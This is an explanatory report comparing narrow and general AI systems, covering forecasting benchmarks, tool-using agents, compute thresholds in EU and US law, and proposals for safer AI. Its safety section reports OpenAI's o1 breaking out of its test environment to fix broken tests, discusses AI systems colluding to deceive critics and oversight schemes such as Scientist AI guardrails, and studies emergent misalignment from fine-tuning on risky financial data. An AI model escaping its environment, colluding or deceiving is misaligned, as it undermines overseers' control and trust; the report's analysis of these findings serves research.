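If the image raises the probability of "enlarged" from 0.1 to 0.3 and s is 1, the adjusted value is 0.5 before the software rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The adjustment doesn't boost words that the model would have written about any animal.

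Few organisations have enough data to copy this approach. V-REX predicted the next token correctly 39% of the time when trained on 15 million pairs. With the same number of training steps, its accuracy fell to 33% with 500,000 pairs and 21% with 100,000.

### Time series

Companies forecast sales, traffic and electricity use from long series of past measurements. They usually use a small specialist program trained on their own series. Since about 2024, developers have also offered general forecasting models, pretrained on many kinds of series, that forecast new ones without further training. In *Assessing the Operational Viability of Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting*, Soni, Das and Guduguntla (2026) compared four specialists with three general models: two versions of Google's TimesFM, with 500 million and 200 million parameters, and Amazon's Chronos, with 200 million.

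The table shows each model's average error as a multiple of the error from simply repeating the last day or week. Lower is better.

| Data | TimesFM 2.0 | TimesFM 2.5 | Chronos | XGBoost | LSTM | PatchTST | DLinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.86 | 1.25 | 1.17 |
| Transformer temperature | 2.58 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Exchange rates | 12.37 | 2.17 | 2.57 | 3.94 | 9.68 | 2.46 | 2.55 |
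| Mixed daily series | 1.43 | 1.23 | 1.21 | 1.76 | 3.74 | 1.41 | 1.21 |

Soni and colleagues attribute the pattern to the kind of knowledge each dataset requires. Rush hours look similar in most cities, so a general model can recognise them. An electrical transformer's temperature depends on the individual transformer, and XGBoost, which builds a large set of decision trees, had learned from about two years of that transformer's history. After a sudden dip, TimesFM 2.0 forecast a lasting change, whereas XGBoost forecast a return to normal.

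XGBoost also benefited from human customisation. The researchers gave it the hour, the day of the week, earlier values and running averages, while PatchTST and DLinear, two newer specialised models, received only the raw series. On road traffic, both newer models did worse than a forecast that repeated the previous day's values.

The ranking depends a good deal on the measure. XGBoost was the best model on all four datasets by both percentage error and root mean square error, including the three where the table ranks another model first. Soni and colleagues acknowledge that the traffic, transformer and mixed data often appear in the pretraining data for general forecasting models. The general models may therefore have been trained on some of the test data. The researchers work at Google, which makes TimesFM.

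XGBoost is clearly faster, making about 9,300 forecasts a second on an ordinary processor, while TimesFM 2.5 makes 3.5 on a GPU. XGBoost is also easy to retrain every day as conditions change. A general model is more useful when there is little historical data. With only 48 hours of data from a traffic sensor, XGBoost had no value from a week earlier and missed the height of the daily peaks, while TimesFM 2.0 predicted both rush hours. A retailer with 100,000 products might also prefer one general model to maintaining thousands of specialised ones.

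Soni and colleagues therefore treat the choice as a routing problem. Their software measures how irregular, variable, seasonal and trending each series is, and sends it to a general model or a specialist. If a general forecast costs 1,000 times as much as a specialist one, and 30% of series go to the general model, the average cost is

0.3 × 1,000 + 0.7 × 1 ≈ 301,

which is 70% less than using the general model for everything. Over 5,089 series, this arrangement had an average error of 0.970, compared with 0.989 for general models alone and 1.178 for specialists alone. But the researchers chose the routing rules using the same 5,089 series, and the specialists in this test were PatchTST and DLinear. They left out XGBoost, the strongest specialist on road traffic, so the specialists' score is probably worse than it needed to be.

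### What these fields have in common

In all these fields, most of the useful data doesn't appear in text. The inputs and outputs have a fixed form, such as a grid of temperatures or a list of sales, and anyone can measure the error by comparing the output with the actual weather or the true diagnosis. Users also often need an answer quickly or on cheap hardware.

Chess has all of these features to an unusual degree. A chess engine can produce its own data by playing against itself, and it needs no knowledge of anything but chess. Every position and move has the same format, the rules decide who won, and the players have little time.

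Some of these features preserve a narrow system's advantage better than others. Programming contests also have fixed formats and automatic scoring, yet general models overtook a specialised system there within months. A clear score makes reinforcement learning easier for developers of general models too. The type of data seems to matter more, since the web is full of programs and explanations of them but contains little that would help a language model predict the temperature of a particular electrical transformer. Limits on time and hardware can make a narrow system the better choice even when it is slightly less accurate.

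The retinal study does not fit this list neatly. Its tasks used images, had a few fixed answers and had a clear measure of error, yet specialised pretraining added little. Fine-tuning partly explains this mismatch, because it made every model in the study narrow. A small fine-tuned network could only name eye diseases, so the best system was still a narrow one, although it had started with general pretraining.

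Training data can help with a task without resembling it. A network trained on ImageNet has to recognise edges, colours and textures, which also helps with photographs of the eye, even though ImageNet isn't a collection of retinal images. In the study, pretraining helped more with colour photographs than with grey cross-sectional scans, which fits this explanation. However, the scans were also an easier test without pretraining, because they came in equal numbers from each category, and this may account for some of the difference. Narrow pretraining should therefore help when general data don't teach the right patterns, not whenever they lack similar examples.

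Physics simulations support this reading. Stanford HAI describes GPhyT, a model trained on 1.8 terabytes of varied simulations, which in the most favourable case did 29 times better than specialised models and could handle some problems outside its training data. Many physical systems obey similar equations, so what a model learns from one can help with another.

### General models that use narrow tools

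A general model that can run other programs can use a narrow system to predict a protein's shape or tomorrow's weather. For example, a chemist might ask for a compound that dissolves in water and is unlikely to be toxic. The language model proposes a molecule, writes it in the notation that a property predictor requires, runs the predictor, reads the result and tries a variation. The accuracy comes from the narrow tool, but the general model does some of the work that a specialist would otherwise do to choose and operate that tool.

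Chemists and materials scientists have built several such systems. ChemToolAgent connects a language model to 137 chemistry tools, and ChatGPT Material Explorer connects one to networks that predict material properties. In ChemAgents, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters controls a robotic laboratory that makes and improves compounds. Stanford HAI also reports that ClimateAgent, a system built for climate research, completed all 85 tasks in a test with an average quality score of 8.32, while GPT-5 scored 3.26.

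Good tools don't guarantee a good result. If a task takes five steps and the model does each correctly 90% of the time, it completes all five only 59% of the time. In BixBench, a test of realistic data analysis in biology, the then-leading models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got about 17% right and had trouble chaining tools and handling files. Both models are now old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

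Calling a narrow tool through a language model can also be much slower than running it directly. An XGBoost forecast takes less than a fifth of a millisecond, far less than a large model needs to write a sentence about it. It makes more sense for the general model to write one program that runs the narrow tool a million times. According to NTI, programming agents are already making computational biology accessible to more people. These agents may well increase the use of narrow systems, since fewer users will need to know how to install and run them.

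### What scientists acknowledge

Abrishami reported for Epoch AI in October 2026 that 17% of biology preprints acknowledge using language models, nearly as many as acknowledge specialised tools such as AlphaFold (*LLM use is acknowledged almost as often as specialized AI tools*).

Similar counts of papers using each kind of system don't show that the two are nearly equal at biology. A researcher might use AlphaFold to predict a structure and ChatGPT to correct the English in the introduction. That paper adds one to each count, although the systems did different tasks. Even a count limited to scientific uses would measure popularity, which also depends on price and convenience.

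Acknowledgements are also a poor measure of use. Researchers usually have to name a structure predictor because their results depend on it, but they can easily leave out a chatbot that edited their prose. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026) describes a Peking University study of more than 75,000 papers published since 2023. Only 76 disclosed the use of AI writing tools, about one in 40 of the papers in which the researchers suspected it.

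Changes in vocabulary suggest much wider use. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Kobak, 2026) estimated from word frequencies that 89% of open-access biomedical papers contained LLM-assisted writing by the end of 2025. It also estimated that language models had helped with 68% of paragraphs in discussion sections and 32% in methods sections. This is consistent with scientists using them more to argue and explain than to describe experiments, but word frequencies can't detect the use of a model to analyse data if it wrote none of the text.

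Mathematicians' acknowledgements are more direct evidence that AI is often used without contributing much to the research. Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* found that the share acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, but only 6% of the August preprints credited AI with a substantial part of the research.

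## Can training compute tell researchers and regulators what a system can do?

Researchers and lawmakers often use training compute as a rough measure of what a model can do, although a DNA model with 200 million parameters can beat one with 40 billion. The measure works fairly well for general-purpose models. When developers train models in the same way on similar data, as OpenAI did with the eight versions of GPT-3, those trained with more compute usually do better on average.

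*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) also describes practical advantages of compute for regulators. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, because runs that cost millions of dollars are planned in advance. A cloud company that rents out the chips can check the figure without seeing the model's design or data. The figure is also hard to manipulate. A developer might lower a model's score on one test without making the model much less useful, but using less compute with the same methods makes the whole model worse. At 2024 prices, the compute for a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP cost about $7 million, and for one of 10²⁶ about $70 million, so a rule based on compute mostly affects companies that can afford to comply.

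Heim and Koessler still call compute a "very crude" proxy for risk. More compute tends to lower a model's loss, a lower loss tends to improve its abilities, and greater abilities tend to increase the risk, but none of these links is exact. If each link had a correlation of 0.8, and each quantity depended only on the one before it, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8³, or about 0.5. On some tasks, larger models have done worse than smaller ones, at least for a while.

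### Averages and single tasks

Compute is a much poorer guide for comparing systems trained on different data. AlphaFold 3 took at most about an eighth as much training compute as GPT-3, but GPT-3 is no use for predicting how a protein and a drug fit together. Gemini 3 Pro beat Intern-S1-Pro on most general tests but did much worse on biological tasks.

The same problem affects forecasts based on a general index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. If the index has risen steadily for two years, a forecaster has some reason to expect general models to keep improving on average. But the index is a poor guide to when an AI system will be able to do a particular task. A narrow system may do it already, or general models may stay poor at it for years because the right data aren't on the web. A researcher who wants to forecast progress in protein design or weather prediction therefore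 needs a record of results in that field, including those from narrow systems.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Training compute can also mislead because developers can improve a model cheaply after pretraining. They might teach it to use a calculator, give it solved examples, or have it write several answers and choose the best. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made what was probably the first systematic estimate of how much such work adds. They expressed each improvement as a compute-equivalent gain (CEG):

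CEG = C′ ÷ C

C is the compute used to train the original model, and C′ is the compute that a model without the improvement would need to reach the same score. Suppose a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP scores 40% on a mathematics test, and 55% once it can use a calculator. If a model without a calculator would need 5×10²⁴ FLOP of training to score 55%, the gain, C′/C, is 5.

Davidson and colleagues looked for published cases in which a smaller, improved model beat a larger, unimproved one; they ran no experiments of their own. In one case, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain on those tests was more than 20. The fine-tuning took about 0.1% as much compute as Toolformer's pretraining.

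The table gives some of their estimates. The third column shows the extra training compute as a share of pretraining compute, and the last shows how much more compute the model then needs to answer a question.

| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | over 26 on one set of language tests, less on others | none | 5 to 50 times |
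| Step-by-step reasoning in the answer | over 9 on many tests | none | 10 times |
| Tool use (Toolformer) | over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | unchanged |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers | over 26 in mathematics | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | about 10 | 2.5% | unchanged |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | about 5 in science, over 67 in mathematics | 10% | unchanged |
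| Training to follow instructions (InstructGPT) | over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other tests | 0.31% | unchanged |

Most of the reported gains were equivalent to multiplying training compute by more than 5, and some by more than 20, usually for less than 1% of the original training compute. No single multiplier can account for customisation, as the InstructGPT row shows, because the same training was equivalent to thousands of times more compute on one kind of task and gave no gain on many others.

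The individual estimates are rough, as Davidson and colleagues acknowledge. Their definition assumes that developers trained every model as efficiently as possible, but OpenAI trained GPT-3 on fewer than two tokens per parameter, which later research found to be far too few. A better-trained model could have matched GPT-3 with less compute, so Toolformer's true gain may be below 20. Some improvements also shift compute from training to use. Using 200 times as much compute per answer adds little expense for someone who needs one answer, but a lot for a company that sells millions.

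In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. On hard science questions and two sets of competition mathematics, the gain from early reasoning models was equivalent to around 10 times the pretraining compute. This method counts every difference between the two models as a benefit of reasoning, so other improvements in o1 would inflate the result. All three tests also have answers that a program can check, and reasoning training may add less on tasks without such answers.

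According to Heim and Koessler, the compute used in notable training runs has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, or tenfold about every 20 months. If customising a model improves it on some tasks as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would, the model can perform those tasks like one that developers would otherwise have built about 20 months later.

Work after pretraining is also using more compute. OpenAI said it had used ten times as much compute for reasoning training in o3 as in o1, four months later, as The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* reports. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 took less total training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on further training of a smaller model. A ranking by training compute would therefore put GPT-4.5 ahead of its successor.

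The size of the base model still matters after customisation. Davidson and colleagues note that many improvements work only once a model is large enough, and that step-by-step reasoning usually helps larger models more. A large model given the same improvements as a small one will often outperform it again.

### Testing a model after customisation

A test of an uncustomised model therefore gives only a lower bound on what people can make it do. The small base models in *PostTrainBench*, for example, scored far below their developers' finished versions. The finished version's score is more useful for judging whether a model could be dangerous, but even that score could rise if somebody finds a better way to customise the model.

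Before releasing gpt-oss, an open model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI tried to measure how capable others could make it. Its researchers fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, the two areas where they were most concerned about misuse. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the fine-tuned model was still less capable than OpenAI's closed model o3 and not much more capable than other open models. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

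That is a much better test than trying out the model as it stands. It suggests that customisation has limits, since OpenAI's own specialists couldn't bring the open model up to the level of o3. But they could only use the methods available in 2025. People who have downloaded a model can apply any method invented later, and its developer can't take the model back. OpenAI also had an interest in the outcome, because it wanted to release the model.

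Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers leave a safety buffer by introducing protective measures before a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. Suppose a developer expects that, before the next full review, improvements will raise performance on some hazardous task as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would. For that task, it should treat a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP like one trained with 10²⁶. The size of the buffer is hard to choose because the gains vary so much from one test to another.

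Nobody can repeat a full set of tests for every fine-tuned copy of a popular model. Heim and Koessler propose testing the original thoroughly, with fine-tuning and other improvements, and repeating the tests from time to time. This should work for improvements the testers have thought of, but it could easily miss those made by a specialist with unusual data, such as a laboratory with thousands of unpublished measurements.

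### Compute thresholds in law

Several governments have nevertheless written compute thresholds into law. These are amounts of training compute above which a developer has extra duties.

Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", the large-scale risk that comes with the most advanced models. The developer must tell the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching this threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that don't comply.

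The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a developer can contest this presumption by arguing that its model is less capable than the compute suggests. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The presumption covers only general-purpose models, so a company could train a weather model with 10²⁶ FLOP without taking on any of these duties.

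The Commission's guidelines, which aren't legally binding, also set out which compute to count. A developer that trains on synthetic data it generated must include the compute used to generate them, even for examples it discarded. It needn't include the compute used to train a teacher model for distillation, but if a model starts from existing parameters, the compute behind those parameters counts. This difference matters for small models made from large ones. Suppose a company has a general-purpose model trained with 2×10²⁵ FLOP. If it prunes the model to a tenth of its size, it presumably has to count the full 2×10²⁵ FLOP, which puts the small model above the threshold. If it instead distils an equally capable small model, it counts only the compute used to generate the teacher's answers and train the student, which could easily be less than 10²⁴ FLOP.

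In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 used a higher threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Companies had to notify the government about models above it and share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53, which became law later that year, and New York's RAISE Act also use 10²⁶. The California law includes compute from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the total, and its strictest requirements apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training compute was above the European threshold but below the American ones, and that Grok 4's was above them all.

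### When does a fine-tuner become a provider?

Many narrow systems start from somebody else's model, so the Commission also had to decide when a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes legally responsible for it as a "provider". Under its guidelines, this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less than a third of the compute that trained the original model. The 8-billion-parameter model that the hospital fine-tunes took 7.2×10²³ FLOP to train, and a third of that is 2.4×10²³. To use that much, the hospital would have to train the whole model on 5 trillion tokens, but it has only 10 million. Heim and Koessler reported in 2024 that fine-tuning usually takes about 1% as much compute as pretraining. The highest share they knew of was 14%, except for a small robotics model called Swift, which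 used about 200%.

Reasoning training comes closer to the line. DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by training its general model V3 further. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took

6 × 37×10⁹ × 14.8×10¹² ≈ 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP,

and a third of that is 1.1×10²⁴. The figure that The Decoder gives for R1, in an account of reasoning training, is about 6×10²³, or 18% of V3's pretraining. DeepSeek owned both models, so the rule didn't apply to it. But if another company had downloaded V3 and done the same work, it wouldn't have become a provider, even though it would have turned an ordinary language model into one that matched o1 on several tests.

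The result also depends on what the original developer discloses. A company that doesn't know how much compute the original model took, and can't estimate it, uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For a general-purpose model without systemic risk, the threshold is 10²³ FLOP, so the limit is 3.3×10²² FLOP. If DeepSeek had kept V3's details secret, the same 6×10²³ FLOP of training would have been 18 times the limit, and the other company would have become a provider.

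A company that crosses the threshold usually has to document only its own changes and the data used to make them. If the original model poses systemic risk, however, the company takes on the full set of duties for the modified model.

The Commission chose a relative limit to treat large and small models equally, because training on the same data takes more compute with a larger model. In full fine-tuning, a company in effect exceeds the limit if it uses more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. This is a reasonable measure of how much new data went into the model, which matters for copyright, but a poor measure of how much the model's abilities changed. The Commission concedes that few modifications may exceed the limit today, and calls it "primarily forward-looking".

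### The dispute over thresholds

The AI researcher Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that fixed compute thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) takes up her argument and lists the main ways a capable model can stay below a threshold. Its developer can use more compute at inference, distil it from a larger model, or fine-tune it.

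Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had misunderstood what thresholds are for. In their view, a threshold should only be a first filter to pick out the few models that deserve a closer look, and the tests that follow should determine which precautions the developer has to take. They compare it with the European rule that online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users must assess their systemic risks. The number of users is easy to count and excludes thousands of small sites, even though it doesn't measure how harmful a platform is.

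This answers part of Hooker's objection. If crossing the threshold leads only to a notification and some tests, including a harmless model by mistake does little harm. Missing a dangerous one is worse, because it triggers no tests. How often that happens depends partly on how quickly the compute needed for a given ability falls. Heim and Koessler expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the compute needed to match an existing level of ability halves every two months. At that rate, abilities that took 10²⁵ FLOP one year would take about 1.7×10²³ the next.

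That estimate is probably near the high end. It relies on subjective weights for levels of ability, and on the model that reached each level with the least compute. Some of those models may have learned from the outputs of larger ones, and the calculation leaves out the compute used to train the larger models. But even if the compute needed fell tenfold each year, after two years 10²³ FLOP would be enough to match the abilities of a model at the European threshold.

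Developers keep training larger models. Epoch AI had listed 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by mid-2025, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) predicts 165 by the end of 2028, with 81 of them above 10²⁶. A fixed compute threshold therefore covers more and more models whose abilities have become ordinary. It also increasingly misses models that are as capable as the ones it was meant to cover but were trained with less compute. Raising the threshold would exclude more of the ordinary models, but it would also miss more of the capable ones.

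European governments have mainly worried about the first. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies (Bertuzzi, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, 2025). Experts including Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. A review was among the Commission's priorities for 2026 (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). But in April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, although Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass 10²⁵ within months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026).

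Heim and Koessler would add other measures as compute becomes less informative, such as the number of users or the results of capability tests. Regulators can't obtain either before a model exists, so compute would remain their only advance warning. Counting training after pretraining doesn't solve the problem either. Adding R1's reasoning training to V3's pretraining gives 3.9×10²⁴ FLOP, still below the European threshold, but the extra training changed what the model could do far more than an 18% increase in compute suggests.

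### Regulation by use

European regulators don't consider training compute for most narrow systems. The AI Act classes many of them as "high-risk" according to what people use them for, including systems that help to choose job applicants, decide who gets a loan, set the price of health insurance or assess students. A program that ranks job applicants with a few hundred decision trees is high-risk even if training took a minute on a laptop. Developers of these systems must meet the high-risk requirements from December 2027, and developers who put AI into products such as medical devices, toys and lifts must meet them from August 2028. According to the Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), lawmakers postponed both dates because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

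Regulation by use suits narrow systems because developers know what their systems are for. If a hiring program is unfair to older applicants, the harm comes from its use in hiring, and a small program can do as much harm as a large one. Heim and Koessler agree that most rules for AI shouldn't depend on compute, and give bias in hiring and education as an example. The two approaches can also apply together. A company that builds a recruitment tool on GPT-5 must meet the rules for recruitment, while OpenAI must meet those for general-purpose models.

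A narrow model whose abilities are dangerous in themselves fits neither approach well. A protein model used only for laboratory research isn't general-purpose, and such research isn't on the list of high-risk uses, so the model would probably be subject to neither set of duties. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the revoked American order set a separate threshold of 10²³ operations, a thousandth of its general limit. Epoch AI estimates that the protein model xTrimoPGLM-100B is above that threshold. AlphaFold 3 is below it, although it is better at predicting how molecules fit together.

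## Is a narrow system safer than a general one?

Someone who calls an AI system narrow may mean that its developers trained it for one task, that it can do only one task, or that its owner lets it do only one task. A system can be narrow in one of these ways and broad in another. The hospital's fine-tuned model had narrow training, but it started as a general model and may still be able to write programs. The shop's chatbot has broad abilities but narrow permission, because it can look up the returns policy and send a filtered answer but can't issue a refund. A share-trading program has one narrow ability, but it has broad permission if its owner lets it spend the firm's money without asking anyone.

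### The case for narrow systems

Michaud and colleagues wanted to build narrow models partly for safety. They suggest that such models may have fewer dangerous abilities, such as knowledge that would help someone make a weapon, and may be easier to understand and verify. They add that people may be less likely to lose control of many narrow tools than of a few general systems, because a system needs a wide range of skills to operate independently in the world. The researchers' experiments on pruning and distillation didn't test whether narrow models are safer.

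The argument about verification is most convincing when a system has few possible outputs. Suppose a shopping assistant can give five kinds of command, for any of 2,000 products, in quantities of up to 20. That makes 200,000 possible outputs, and an ordinary program can check each one against the shop's rules before the command runs. A general model that writes 200 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible outputs. But the shop could put GPT-4.1 behind the same check and accept only the same 200,000 commands, so the protection comes from limiting which commands are accepted, whichever model writes them.

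*Smaller, safer AI models may be key to unlocking business value*, a Computer Weekly opinion article by an executive at the software company NinjaOne, argues that task-specific models are safer because they have limited access rights and expose less data. However, a company can limit a large model's access rights too. The article does not compare incidents involving large and small models.

The argument about independent action does depend on ability. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a case in which OpenAI's o1 broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. To do that, a system has to notice a problem, understand the computer it is running on and write the right commands. A network that can only grade photographs of the retina has none of these skills, however accurate it becomes.

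### Tools, services and Scientist AI

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed in 2011 that advanced AI could remain a tool. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes the proposal at length and argues against it. In Karnofsky's account, tools and agents both calculate which action would best serve some purpose. A tool then shows the result to a person, as Google Maps does with a route, whereas an agent carries out the action. Because the difference is whether the system is allowed to act, a tool could in principle cover every subject.

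In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. The Go program AlphaGo is highly capable but narrow, a small language model is general but not very capable, and a bot that bids in auctions is autonomous but neither general nor very capable. Aguirre would allow all three of these systems, take great care with systems that combine two of the properties, and keep developers from building systems that combine all three properties at or above the level of the best humans. He proposes legal limits on the compute used to train and run AI. He would also make developers of the most dangerous systems liable for any harm those systems cause, and exempt developers of more limited systems. The compute limits would share the weaknesses of existing compute thresholds.

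Aguirre accepts that tools can cause harm. In a later chapter, *Engineering the future*, he says that a chainsaw can injure its user but isn't dangerous in the way a pet tiger is. He wants an autonomous tool to come with a guarantee, meaning a probability of failure and a reason to believe that figure. If a system takes a million actions a year, and each has a one-in-ten-million chance of going beyond its permitted scope, its owner should expect one such failure every ten years. Engineers can already prove simple properties of short programs, such as that a person can shut the program down. Doing the same for a large neural network is much harder, so proofs may arrive sooner for the software that limits a model's permissions than for the model itself. Aguirre also accepts that giving up the most capable systems would delay some cures.

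*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that would help researchers in many sciences, including AI safety, without pursuing goals of its own. The design limits agency more than breadth. Scientist AI could also act as a guardrail for other companies' agents. For example, if an agent proposed to delete a database, Scientist AI could estimate the chance of serious harm, and ordinary software would block the action if the estimate was too high. A guardrail for general agents would need very broad knowledge to understand whatever they might do. Scientist AI is therefore a proposal for a safer general system, and evidence about narrow abilities is little help in judging whether it would work.

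The most detailed alternative to a single general agent is comprehensive AI services, which Drexler proposed in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), before today's large language models. Many systems would each do a bounded task, such as translating a text, designing a part or checking a proof. One of the services would be developing new services. Together, the systems could eventually do anything a general agent could, but no single system would have all the abilities or pursue a goal of its own across all of them.

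Drexler illustrates this with cancer research. Earlier writers had warned that a superintelligent agent told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. Drexler replies that medical research consists of many different jobs, and that nobody would sensibly hand them all to one agent as a single task. One system could model cells, another could plan experiments and a third could criticise the plans. Doctors, patients, regulators and legislators would still decide what to fund and what to try on people. Their approval is already part of the work, so the developers wouldn't first have to define human welfare completely.

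In Drexler's scheme, a service can have broad knowledge of the world and still do a narrow job. A translation system does better if it knows about sport, law and chemistry, but its job is still to turn one text into another. Developers can limit a service by controlling what information it receives, how large it is and what it remembers between jobs. They can also have several systems propose answers and others look for faults in them.

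Drexler thinks it would be hard for such systems to collude in deceiving people, because a single honest critic could expose the deception. If three critics each catch 80% of bad plans and make their mistakes independently, all three miss only 0.8% of bad plans (0.2³), but if they are copies of one model with different prompts, they may all miss the same 20%. The scheme therefore needs critics that make different mistakes, which is harder to arrange when most companies build on a few base models.

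Drexler also lists serious risks. Advanced services would make it easier to build a dangerous general agent, and he expects someone will build one unless others actively prevent it. He hopes that people would by then have powerful services to help them defend themselves. People could also use the services to do harm. Interacting services could begin to behave like an agent that nobody designed, and he sees "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents.

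### Danger within one domain

A system can be dangerous even if its abilities are narrow. Models that help biologists design proteins or analyse DNA can be used for harm as well as for medicine. Villalobos and Atanasov checked a database of more than 360 biological models for four kinds of safeguard: filtering the training data, evaluating the risks, refusing some requests and controlling who has access. Fewer than 3% of the models had any of these.

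This figure shows how rare safeguards are, but many biological models are probably too weak or too harmless to need them. Villalobos and Atanasov also found that the most capable models, such as ESM3 and AlphaFold 3, tend to have more safeguards. The figure doesn't measure how well those safeguards work. Still, it is a good reason not to treat a model as safe just because it is specialised. The developer has to ask what the model's one ability could be used for.

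General models also make narrow ones easier to use, so the risk from a biological model depends partly on which other systems can call it. Aguirre concedes that tools could give more people abilities that used to require a team of experts. He recommends strong limits on which models developers release to the public, because users can usually remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded.

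Even a harmless-looking ability can be risky when a system has broad permission to use it. Branwen gives the example of Knight Capital, a trading firm whose automated system went wrong. Firms that trade at very high speed can't have people approve each trade, so losses can mount before anyone understands the problem. Trading software can do this kind of damage even if it has no information about the world outside the market.

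### Emergent misalignment

Many supposedly narrow systems are fine-tuned general models, and they may keep most of their earlier abilities. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards. A separate problem is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad example also behaves harmfully on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues demonstrated this with examples such as computer code with security flaws.

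*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B, a general model with 70 billion parameters, on risky financial data. This training raised the share of its answers counted as misaligned in a test of general behaviour from zero to 40.7%. The model also became less honest on MASK, a separate test.

The researchers then tried to correct the model without retraining it. As a network processes a prompt, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. They had found a direction in the original model's activations that was associated with honesty, and they pushed the fine-tuned model's activations in that direction, using two versions of the method.

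| Model | Misaligned answers | Average alignment score | Honesty on MASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0% | 98.7 | 56.3% |
| Fine-tuned on risky financial data | 40.7% | 45.2 | 46.2% |
| Fine-tuned, first correction | 24.2% | 60.9 | 79.4% |
| Fine-tuned, second correction | 20.8% | 60.6 | 74.6% |

The correction made the model more honest than the original, which means the fine-tuning hadn't destroyed whatever the model uses to represent honesty. But at least a fifth of the corrected model's answers were still misaligned, so dishonesty can't be the whole problem.

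Comparing a model before and after training on risky financial advice doesn't show whether the bad content caused the change, because any fine-tuning on financial advice might have made the model somewhat worse. A better experiment also trains a copy on sound financial advice in the same format. If the risky advice raised the rate of misaligned answers to 40% and the sound advice raised it to 5%, only the remaining 35 percentage points could be due to the bad content. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) presents a set of tests in which each harmful training set has a harmless counterpart. The tests measure eight kinds of misaligned behaviour separately, and also check whether the model has become less capable, less coherent or more likely to refuse requests.

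These extra measurements matter because a single misalignment rate can mislead. Another 2026 study, which the benchmark paper cites, found that the rate changes substantially when researchers score the same answers with a different judge or cut-off. Suppose five answers score 10, 25, 35, 45 and 90 for alignment. With a cut-off of 30, two count as misaligned, and with a cut-off of 50, four do. The study also found that the usual measure doesn't distinguish a harmful model from one that has become worse at answering. The 40.7% figure is still good evidence of a large change, but comparing it with a rate from another experiment could be misleading.

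The effect has appeared in several model families, at different sizes and with different fine-tuning methods. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites experiments that produced it with a single rank-1 LoRA adapter, which for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix contains only 8,192 numbers. A change this small seems more likely to make the model use something it learned in pretraining than to teach it new ways to behave badly in many subjects. Researchers still disagree about why narrow examples have such broad effects.

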